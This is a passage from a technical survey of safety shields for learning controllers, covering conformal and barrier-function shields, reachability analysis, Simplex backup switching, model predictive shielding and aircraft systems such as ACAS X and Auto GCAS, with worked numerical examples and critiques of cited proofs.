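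For a one-step horizon, the method estimates the weights by least squares and computes the probability that each action keeps the system in the set. It then subtracts a margin, which is large where the data contain few similar states and actions. An action is allowed if the resulting lower bound is at least 1 − ε. For longer horizons, the method works backwards one step at a time, as value iteration does.

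The growing step uses transitions recorded while a learner trains under the current shield. It starts from all safe states and removes states until the set stops changing. As data accumulate and the margins shrink, later searches can produce larger sets.

The shield does not use the new set yet. The confidence calculation is valid for a set chosen before seeing the data, but the search chose this one because it scored well on the same data. The certifying step therefore collects fresh transitions with a fixed policy that does not depend on the growing step. It runs the calculation once, without searching, and accepts the set only if every state in it passes. Otherwise the old shield stays in place.

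At a 95% confidence level, an invalid set passes this test with probability at most 5%. As with repeated updates of a learned model, repeated attempts weaken this guarantee, even if each test uses fresh data. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that, for horizons longer than one step, freely combining allowed actions from different steps can break the guarantee, as with the delivery robot's two shortcuts.

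The method was tested on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car had to stay within limits on position and speed. With the learning algorithm DQN, all 30 shielded training runs stayed within these limits, compared with 9 of 30 unshielded runs, and the car reached the goal in 28 runs with the shield and 23 without it. With another algorithm, SARSA, the shield improved safety by the same amount, but the car reached the goal in 20 runs with the shield and 23 without it.

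These results show that the shield can work in practice, but they do not test its probabilistic guarantee. The simulated car moves without randomness, and no finite list of features can describe such a system exactly as a linear MDP if it has infinitely many possible next states. The theory also subtracts a correction for rounding states to a grid. With the experiment's 108 features and 200-by-30 grid, that correction would be above 10. Since no probability exceeds 1, applying the correction literally would leave no safe states.

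### How per-step guarantees decay

If the risk of leaving the safe set is at most ε at each step, the risk over K steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^K. The bound for the conformal shield has the same form. At ten decisions a second, K is 36,000 for one hour.

| Risk per step, ε | Bound on violation, 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 45% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 97% |
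| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 3.5% |

With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of an hour without a violation is about 2 in 10¹⁶. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the designer needs ε ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/K) to keep the total risk within a safety limit p. For an hour and p = 0.01, ε can be at most about 0.00000028.

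The true risk can be far lower than the bound, which assumes that the system takes the full risk ε in every step. A robot in the middle of the path takes almost no risk. In simulations with ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, Mestres and colleagues measured a violation rate far below the 88% that the bound allows.

How much a smaller ε increases the required distance from the edge depends on how well the designer knows the noise. If the robot's errors are known to be normal, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the distance from 15 to 24 cm. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a safe distance for any distribution, but the same reduction in ε increases it from 1.6 to 50 metres, and neither distance fits on a path one metre wide.

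Recorded disturbances can replace these assumptions. The scenario approach allows only actions that would have been safe under every disturbance on record. For a single real-valued action, a sufficient number of records is

(2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

where β is the probability, for each step, that the data mislead the shield. For an hour with ε = 0.000001 and 99% confidence overall, β is 0.01/36,000 and the robot needs about 32 million records.

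### Barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function gives a bound for K steps at once. The designer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in safe states and negative elsewhere. For the robot, h(y) = 0.25 − y² falls from 0.25 at the centre to 0 at the edges. The shield then allows only actions that satisfy

E[h(x′)] ≥ α · h(x)

where E is the average over the random next state x′, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The average safety margin may therefore shrink by at most a factor of α per step.

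Let M be the largest value of h and x₀ the starting state. If the controller always meets the condition, then

P(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M) · α^K

This is a special case of a theorem that Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, adapted from older work on stability. The proof follows one quantity through the run:

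1. Let Wk = M/α^K − h(xk)/α^k, where xk is the state after k steps. Since h is at most M, Wk is never negative during the K steps.
2. By the condition on h, the average of the next value Wk+1 is at most the present value Wk. A process with this property is a supermartingale.
3. If the system is outside the safe set after k steps, h(xk) is negative, so Wk is above M/α^K.
4. Ville's inequality says that a supermartingale that is never negative rises above a level λ with probability at most W0/λ. Setting λ = M/α^K gives the bound.

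For the robot, α can be at most 0.99, because even at the centre the bumps reduce the average of h from 0.25 to 0.2475. If α = 0.99 and the robot starts at the centre, the bound is 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

The 63% bound is far too high for a robot that returns to the centre at every step, since that robot would leave the path only after a bump of ten standard deviations. But the bound must also cover a robot that corrects only 0.5% of its distance from the centre at each step, because the condition allows it. That robot's errors accumulate, and after 100 steps their standard deviation would be about 40 cm if the path had no edges.

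A better choice is h(y) = 1 − (2y)⁸, which stays close to 1 over most of the path and drops steeply near the edges. Small bumps at the centre hardly change h, so α can be 0.9999989, and the bound for 100 steps falls to about 0.01%. Such a function is easy to find for one variable but much harder to find for a system with many variables.

If the noise is unbounded, even a good h cannot give a useful bound for an unlimited run. Cosner and colleagues note that a disturbance large enough to push the system out of a bounded safe set in one step will eventually occur.

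Another error comes from evaluating h at the average next position instead of averaging h over all next positions. With the quadratic h and α = 0.99, this error would let a robot at the centre steer 5 cm away from it in one step, while the correct condition allows no deviation. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction for the noise variance. They simulated a four-legged robot on a narrow path, with 50 runs per controller. The corrected filter had fewer and smaller violations than the ordinary filter or the unfiltered controller.

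Later work tightens or extends the bounds. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) replaces Ville's inequality, which requires h to have an upper limit, with Freedman's. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) lets the barrier function change from step to step. This suits moving obstacles and allows the condition to depend on how many steps remain.

A search for a barrier function can fail even when the system is safe, because the conditions may be stricter than necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives conditions that are both sufficient and necessary for systems in continuous time. The proof derives the exact safety probability from a partial differential equation, so finding the right function may be as hard as solving that equation.

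### Computing the risk from every state

Stochastic reachability analysis computes the minimal risk over a finite horizon directly. It is value iteration with an integral in place of the sum:

Vk+1(x) = the smallest value of ∫ Vk(x′) · f(x′ | x, u) dx′ over the actions u

Here f is the probability density of the next state, and V is 1 outside the safe set. For the robot that can correct by only 0.1, this calculation would give a negligible risk when starting from the centre, although no invariant set exists for ε = 0.001.

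Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a related method for continuous time. Like the classical shield, it usually assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size and treats them as adversarial rather than random. Solving a partial differential equation gives the states from which the controller can stay safe against every such disturbance.

Both methods usually store their results on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables:

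| State variables | Grid points, at 100 per variable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 10²⁴ |

A basic drone model has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Methods that check a recovery plan at each step avoid computing a safe set over all these variables, and other methods approximate the set with a neural network.

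### Turning a long-run probability into a condition on the present action

Barrier conditions are quick to check, while reachability analysis covers the long run. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, combine the two. Let F(x) be the probability that the system stays safe for the next T seconds from state x. Their shield allows an action only if

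expected rate of change of F ≥ −r · (F(x) − (1 − p))

where r is a positive constant and p is the safety limit. If p is 0.1 and r is 1 per second, F may fall by 0.05 a second on average when it is 0.95. At 0.9 it must not fall on average, and at 0.85 it must rise by 0.05 a second.

The condition is "myopic" because it concerns only the immediate effect of the current action. In many systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force does. The condition is then a linear inequality in the action, which makes the projection easy to compute.

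The shield uses F and its first and second derivatives, and the hard part is computing them before run time. The designer can define F for the controller's own policy and estimate it from simulated runs, or define F as the probability under the safest policy. The second option requires dynamic programming, which can take a great deal of computation for systems with many variables. If the controller is still learning, the first option requires a fixed reference policy, because F would otherwise change with every update.

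Wang and colleagues proved that if F starts above 1 − p and the controller always meets the condition, the average of F stays at or above 1 − p. Like other moving-window guarantees, this one limits the risk in each window of T seconds, not over the whole run.

They compared this shield with three others in simulation, always taking the riskiest action each one allowed. In a one-dimensional system with p = 0.1 and T = 10 seconds, this shield kept the average of F close to 0.9, while the others let it fall much lower. A second system had a trap, a region that was still safe but where actions had no effect and the system drifted towards danger. There, the average of F stayed near 0.8 with this shield and fell to 0 with the others.

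That is better than the alternatives but below 0.9. It probably falls short because no action in the trap can raise F, so the controller cannot always meet the condition. The same is true after any violation, when F is 0 and no action can raise it immediately. The theorem therefore does not cover systems in which a violation can happen whatever actions the controller takes.

### Tests on robots

Mestres and colleagues tested a stochastic barrier function on a four-legged Unitree robot. The robot had to walk along a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with slippery plates on a ramp that sloped to one side. They recorded the disturbances over 5,000 steps and used Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. The robot repeatedly slid off the course with the unfiltered controller and with a filter that ignored the noise. The stochastic filter kept it on the course in four of five runs.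 This result supports accounting for the noise, but five runs are too few to estimate the remaining risk well, because a filter that failed half the time would succeed in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time.

Other recent tests used learned approximations of reachability analysis. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled delivery robot completed all ten obstacle courses with either of two learned filters, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. Ten courses is a small sample, and a robot that failed a quarter of the time would complete all ten about 6% of the time. The filter's guarantee does not apply while the robot is outside the network's predicted safe set.

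*Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a learned filter to a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, far too many for a grid. The robot had to jump across a 25 cm gap. In simulation, with 1,000 episodes per filter, a filter that only avoided danger rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also required reaching the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall while landing. The most successful filter required the robot to cross safely, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The real robot also made the jump with this filter.

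## Backup controllers and switching at run time

Before each action, a robot with reliable brakes only has to check that it could still brake to a halt afterwards. If it could not, it brakes immediately instead. This design checks one manoeuvre from one state, so it does not have to find every state from which the robot could stay safe, and it avoids grids that grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

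### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching to a backup controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines two algorithms, one for features and one for safety (Crenshaw, 2008). The first is the main controller, which performs well but has not been verified, and the second is a backup controller simple enough to verify. A monitor observes the system's state and the main controller's proposed action, and a switching rule determines which controller acts.

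The rule depends on the backup's recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control.

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. It needs 2 metres to stop. Keeping its speed for another half second adds 1 metre, so the rule allows this only if the nearest obstacle is at least 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres the backup brakes at once, and the robot stops half a metre from the obstacle.

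The designer can work out the recoverable states in advance or have the system check recoverability at run time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that precomputed conditions take little computation at run time but become overcautious when the underlying proof covers only a small region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, the architecture prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

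### Why switching is safe, and what randomness changes

Without randomness, the safety proof is an induction:

1. The run starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the main controller's action leads to a recoverable state, the system takes it, so the next state is recoverable.
3. Otherwise the backup acts. It could already bring the system to safety from the present state, so it can still do so one step later.

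In a random system, "recoverable" can only mean that the backup succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and the third step no longer holds. Suppose ε is 1% and the robot starts to brake. After one time step, it has a 90% chance of being on dry ground, where braking always works, and a 10% chance of being on ice, where braking fails 10% of the time. The average failure probability is 1%, as required, but a robot on the ice is no longer recoverable at that level.

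A different argument still bounds the risk. If a violation occurs, only the backup has acted since the main controller's last action, so the violation is a failure of the recovery that the system checked at that time. Each such recovery fails with probability at most ε, and adding these probabilities over T steps gives a total risk of at most T · ε. Like other per-step guarantees, this bound weakens as the run gets longer, but steps on which the backup acts add nothing to the sum.

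The argument also requires a place where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a parked position. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, such a place may not exist.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) applied the run-time check to learned controllers in deterministic systems. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. It allows the action if the simulated run reaches a known invariant set without a violation. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can treat the check as failed and use the backup.

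The backup consists of a recovery policy, which brings the system close to rest, and a simple feedback controller, which then holds it there. Only the feedback controller needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network because the shield checks each recovery before relying on it.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move while balancing a pole, with neural networks trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the unshielded controller was also safe, so the shield only reduced its reward. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded controller visited were safe, while the shielded controller stayed safe. A version without the recovery policy was just as safe but could hardly move the cart, because it had to stay inside the invariant set.

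### How many simulated runs are enough

In a random system, one successful simulated recovery is weak evidence that recovery is reliable. If each recovery fails with probability ε, then n independent simulations all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on ε at about 3/n after n runs without a failure.

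Statistical model predictive shielding, a 2021 extension of Bastani's method, applies such a test at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, give its sample size as

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) + 1

where 1 − δ is the confidence level.

| Tolerated failure probability | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
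|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Goodall and Belardinelli say that a tolerance of 0.00001 requires 46,000 runs, but their formula gives that number for a tolerance of 0.0001. Even at this looser tolerance and 95% confidence, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to simulate 300,000 recoveries a second.

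If the shield runs new simulations at every step, the designer can bound the total risk without a separate confidence level. An action whose recovery fails with probability q passes all n simulations with probability (1 − q)^n, so it adds at most q · (1 − q)^n to the risk. This product never exceeds about 0.37/n, because very dangerous actions rarely pass and nearly harmless ones add little risk. About 37,000 simulations per step are therefore enough to keep the risk of a 1,000-step run below 1%. This calculation assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the shield does not retest a rejected action until it passes.

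Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate where the recovery will go instead of counting failures. They simulate many recoveries and draw a box around the simulated states at each future step. The shield allows the action if all the boxes lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. For a state with n variables, their formula requires

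N ≥ (n · ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²

simulations to ensure that the box for one step misses the true state with probability at most ε. With four variables and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 605,000. The formula is very cautious. A textbook argument for the smallest box around the samples needs only (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ), or about 5,300. In both cases, the bound for the whole recovery is ε times the number of boxes.

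Li and Bastani saved time by computing the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reusing them everywhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. The shielded controller stayed safe in all 150 runs of each of three simulated tasks. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with a failure probability of 2% in each task. In the hardest task, the shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

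### Planning a better recovery

A fixed backup may brake hard when slowing down slightly would be enough. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a suitable recovery at every step. If the main controller proposes action u₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖v₀ − u₀‖² over all plans v₀, v₁, …, v_{N−1}

where each plan must keep the predicted states safe and end in a known invariant set. The system executes v₀ and then plans again. If the next problem has no solution, or the solver runs out of time, the system can continue with the rest of the last plan.

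For the robot 2.5 metres from an obstacle, the fixed backup brakes at 1 m/s². Braking at 0.47 m/s² for the next half second still leaves room to stop, so the filter applies that instead and changes the proposed action by less than half as much as the backup would.

Bastani describes an early version, model predictive safety certification, which only checks whether a safe plan exists from the next state. Work on it focused on linear systems, where the planning problem is easy to solve. In nonlinear systems, the solver may miss a plan that exists, which makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe. With random disturbances, the plan also needs safety margins, such as Li and Bastani's boxes.

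These filters stay close to the proposed action, which does not always make the most progress. If the main controller keeps heading for a wall, a small correction may leave the robot standing in front of it. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner to choose recovery actions for their reward. When the main controller's action fails the check, the planner searches five steps ahead. It considers only states from which the ordinary backup could still take over, and it adds the learner's estimate of the reward beyond those five steps. If it finds no plan, the ordinary backup acts. The learner also trains on the planner's actions, so it gradually needs fewer corrections.

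In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. The difference was largest in a task where the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. There the planner reduced interventions from 240 to 24 and raised the reward from −0.9 to 13.0. With the ordinary backup, the robot kept retreating from the first wall and rarely learned to get through. In five tasks without moving obstacles, the planner clearly helped in two and did slightly worse in one.

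Banerjee and colleagues also proved that the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γ^n, where n is the number of planned steps and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, planning five steps reduces this factor by only 5%, so the experiments support the use of short plans better than the theorem does. The method requires an exact deterministic model. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised Python.

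### Limiting the risk of the whole run

*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) starts from a safety limit p, the maximum tolerable probability of a violation over a finite horizon. Unlike the simulation-based methods, it divides the state space into a grid and computes the minimal risk of each cell in advance. The backup controller is the policy that achieves this minimal risk.

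During the run, a supervisor keeps a record r, which starts at 1. At each step, it multiplies r by the probability that the executed action does not cause an immediate violation. It accepts the main controller's next action a in state s if

r · (1 − Qmin(s,a)) ≥ 1 − p

With p = 0.2, the delivery robot can take the first shortcut, because 1 · 0.81 is above 0.8. The record then falls to 0.9, and the supervisor rejects the second shortcut because 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729, which is below 0.8. If the robot skips the first shortcut and stays on the main path, the record stays at 1 and the supervisor allows the second shortcut.

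Zhong and colleagues state that this rule keeps the total risk within p, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the inequality holds on every path, including those where the supervisor has rejected an action and even the safest action is too risky. Suppose p is 0.5 and the first action leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and to a good state or a poor state with probability 0.4 each. The minimal risk is 0 in the good state and 0.5 in the poor one. The first action has a risk of 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.4, so the supervisor accepts it. In the good state the record is 0.8, and the supervisor accepts an action with a risk of 0.375, because 0.8 · (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. The total risk is then 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.375 = 0.55, which exceeds p.

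The record includes the crash the run escaped but not the extra danger of the poor state. A budget shield avoids this error because the controller has to divide the permitted risk between the two states in advance.

Both case studies stayed within their limits over a million simulated runs each, even though Zhong and colleagues used a deliberately bad main controller that always failed on its own.

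| | Room heating | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per run | 40 | 8,186 |
| Limit on violations | 1% | 0.05% |
| Violations with the supervisor | 0.98% | 0.042% |
| Violations with the backup alone | 0.82% | 0.011% |
| Main controller's actions accepted | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Time per check | 33 microseconds | 32 microseconds |

Both systems have only one state variable, and the method already used 2,000 grid cells for the temperature and 20,000 for the traffic density.

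### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (AAMAS 2026) learn the system's dynamics instead of assuming they are known. They use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a margin of error, which is wider where there are few data. From the current state, the shield predicts the average and spread of the states that would follow if the main controller acted once and the backup then took over. It turns each prediction into an ellipsoid that should contain nearly all the possible states. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. This check requires no sampling, and a stricter tolerance only makes the ellipsoids larger.

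The designer must supply a linear backup controller and an invariant set in which it keeps the system safe. The theory also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that disturbances have a known maximum size, that the learned margins of error are valid with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Under these assumptions, if step t has a tolerance of εₜ, the violation probability over the run is at most the sum of the εₜ. The tolerances can shrink over time so that the sum stays finite even for an unlimited run, but the check then becomes steadily stricter.

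The proof of the guarantee is incomplete. It shows that each ellipsoid contains the state with probability at least 1 − εₜ, but a recovery succeeds only if all of them do. Without a further argument, the failure probability of a 100-step recovery could be up to 100 times εₜ. Li and Bastani include this factor in their bound.

The normality assumption is also hard to check. In the obstacle tasks, the predicted states failed a statistical test of normality at more than half of the steps. The deviations were small, but a test on 5,000 samples provides little evidence about events with a probability of one in 10,000.

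Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with four others on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows the average return of selected methods after training. The three shielded methods had no violations at that point, while CPO, the constrained learning method described earlier, was unsafe in some runs.

| Task | Learned model | Model predictive shielding | Dynamic version | CPO | CPO: share of safe runs |
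|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Obstacle, second version | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Obstacle, fourth version | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 92.4% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The new learned shield had the highest return of the consistently safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, counting ties. Several of its leads are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so it did about as well as the other two shields. It did so with less information, since they had an exact model and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. The learned shield still allowed some safety violations early in training, before its learned margins of error were reliable.

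The theoretical guarantee for these tasks is a safety probability between 90% and 99%. For the 200-step cart-pole task, the guarantee is 98%, which matches a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, although the paper's results table gives 0.00001.

The hopping robot has 11 state variables, more than any other system in the comparison. The shield intervened at every step with this robot, so the backup chose every action and the robot earned its reward just for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup and the size of its invariant set.

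In a timing test on the cart-pole with a 100-step recovery, the check took 6.5 seconds. A version with 5,000 samples took 116 seconds.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Work at each step | Effect on the main controller | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precomputed region | Check one condition | Often blocks it if the region is small | Verified recoverable region |
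| Model predictive shielding | Simulate one recovery | Replaces blocked actions with the backup's | Deterministic model, invariant set |
| Statistical version | Simulate hundreds to hundreds of thousands of recoveries | Stricter as the tolerance shrinks | Accurate random simulator, invariant set |
| Predictive safety filter | Solve a planning problem | Changes the action as little as possible | Model suited to fast planning, invariant set |
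| Dynamic version | Simulate one recovery; search for a plan if it fails | Replaces blocked actions with rewarding ones | Deterministic model, invariant set |
| Whole-run limit | Look up stored risks | Accepts risk until the limit is nearly used up | Few state variables |
| Learned model | Predict a series of ellipsoids | Stricter where data are scarce | Linear backup, invariant set |

Most of these methods need a region where the backup is known to be safe. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) identifies this requirement as a limitation of model predictive shielding and its robust and dynamic versions. A robot that can stop almost anywhere has a large safe region and rarely needs its backup. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup must bring it to a safe state, such as a holding pattern with enough fuel to reach an airport.

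### Switching too late

A monitor that checks only the current state can switch to the backup controller too late. At 2.5 metres from the obstacle, the delivery robot can still stop in time, so such a monitor lets it continue. Half a second later, the robot is 1.5 metres away but needs 2 metres to stop.

As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* explains, a common remedy is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step, which is 1 metre here. The margin must also allow for the time the check takes. If the robot keeps driving during a 0.4-second planning step, it travels another 0.8 metres.

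### Switching back and forth

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller resumes once the system is safe and stable again. Model predictive shielding returns control as soon as one proposed action passes the check. This keeps interruptions short, but the robot may alternate between accelerating and braking every half second. In a random system, each return to the main controller adds to the risk bound.

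A gap between the two thresholds reduces the switching. For example, the robot could start braking when the obstacle is less than 3 metres away but resume only when it is at least 4 metres away. The drawback is that the cautious backup stays in control for longer.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by executing a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it. The safety check therefore has to cover the blended command.

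### Faults that affect both controllers

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault can also crash the backup or the monitor, leaving the system unprotected. Running the backup and monitor on separate hardware removes this shared fault, but they may still rely on the same sensors, power supply or system model as the main controller.

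Even a rare fault that affects both the main controller and the monitor can dominate the risk. Suppose a robot's main controller proposes a dangerous action on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the robot crashes about once in a million trips. If a frozen camera image causes both failures on one trip in 10,000, crashes become about 100 times as frequent.

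A physical fault can also shrink the recoverable region. If the robot's brakes wear out, a monitor designed for good brakes switches too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address some of these faults with RSimplex, a version of Simplex. Its backup controller tolerates certain physical failures, and a second monitor, which estimates how far the system deviates from its model, can also trigger the switch.

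## Assurance methods for aircraft and road vehicles

Aircraft and cars already carry components that check or replace the actions of a pilot or a computer, and some of these components work much like shields. Manufacturers must convince an aviation authority or vehicle regulator that the vehicle is safe, and a proof about a model is only part of the evidence they need.

### Advice from a table of costs

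When two aircraft come too close, a collision avoidance system advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the next generation of these systems. Its advisories come from an MDP whose states record the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft pass each other and the advisory already in force. The designers compute the expected cost of every advisory in every state by a method like value iteration, and the aircraft carries the results as a table.

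In flight, measurements of the other aircraft's position are uncertain, so ACAS X averages each advisory's cost over the states that fit the measurements, weighted by their likelihood, and issues the advisory with the lowest average. The conformal shield described earlier instead requires an action to be safe in every state of its set, without weighting the states.

The penalties cover unnecessary alerts as well as collisions, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no reason. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. If an advisory to climb would lower the collision probability from 0.004 to 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.011 with the advisory and 0.004 without it, so the system stays silent. If the advisory would lower the probability from 0.05 to 0.002, the expected penalty is 0.012 with the advisory and 0.05 without it, so the system issues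 the advisory.

With these costs, the system issues an advisory only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01. This rule is close to the difference threshold that Heck and colleagues tested and has the same weakness. If ten encounters each have a collision risk of 0.009 without an advisory, the system issues none, and the total risk is 8.6%. The real risks are far smaller, but the table alone does not limit their sum. Designers therefore simulate many encounters, check how often collisions and alerts occur, and adjust the costs accordingly.

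### A proof that disagreed with the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the table against a proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each advisory, they worked out the region of states in which following it is certain to prevent a collision, assuming that the other aircraft keeps its course and that the pilot responds within a given time and with at least a given acceleration.

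*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the form of the theorem. At each step, the system either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one, and it may issue a new one only if the current state is in that advisory's safe region. If the encounter also starts in a safe region, no collision can occur, however long the encounter lasts. The classical shield relies on the same argument, but uses a stored winning region instead of formulas.

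Whether an advisory is judged safe depends heavily on the assumptions about the pilot. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass each other in 10 seconds and need 30 metres of vertical separation. One pilot is advised to climb at 7.6 m/s and accelerates upwards at 2.5 m/s² to reach that rate. If the pilot responds after 4 seconds, the aircraft climbs 34 metres before the two pass, which is enough. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds, it climbs only 26 metres.

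When Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with a version of ACAS X then in development, they found states in which its advice was unsafe. Such a conflict doesn't always mean that the table is wrong, because the table allows a small collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts, and a later advisory can correct the present one. The basic theorem requires the present advisory to be enough on its own. But if the table gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available, the designers have a specific case to examine, which a simulation of random encounters might never have produced.

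The assumption that the other aircraft keeps its course can fail, because its pilot may also react. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions. This covers more encounters, but a shield that must be safe against every move of the other aircraft allows fewer actions.

### Pulling up at the last moment

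Fighter pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and climbs, and compares it with a map of the terrain. This is model predictive shielding with a fixed backup. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to roll level, and then curves upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses about 190 metres of height during the roll and 210 during the pull-up, so the system has to start the recovery at about 400 metres above flat ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the prediction.

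Acting much earlier would be safer but would interfere with low flying, which is part of a fighter pilot's job. The requirements quoted by Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command for combat aircraft, include activating only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system. A shield would normally not let a learned controller override it, because its purpose is to guard against that controller.

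The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots from ground collisions since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the rescued pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but they cannot confirm that percentage because they don't include any crashes the system failed to prevent.

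The F-35 has had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2019. A related system prevents collisions between aircraft, and the Air Force is combining the two. This is difficult because pulling up to avoid a mountain may take an aircraft towards another one.

### A standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers normally show that software is safe by controlling how they specify, write and test it. That approach does not suit a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative. It follows the Simplex design, so the complex function can remain unverified.

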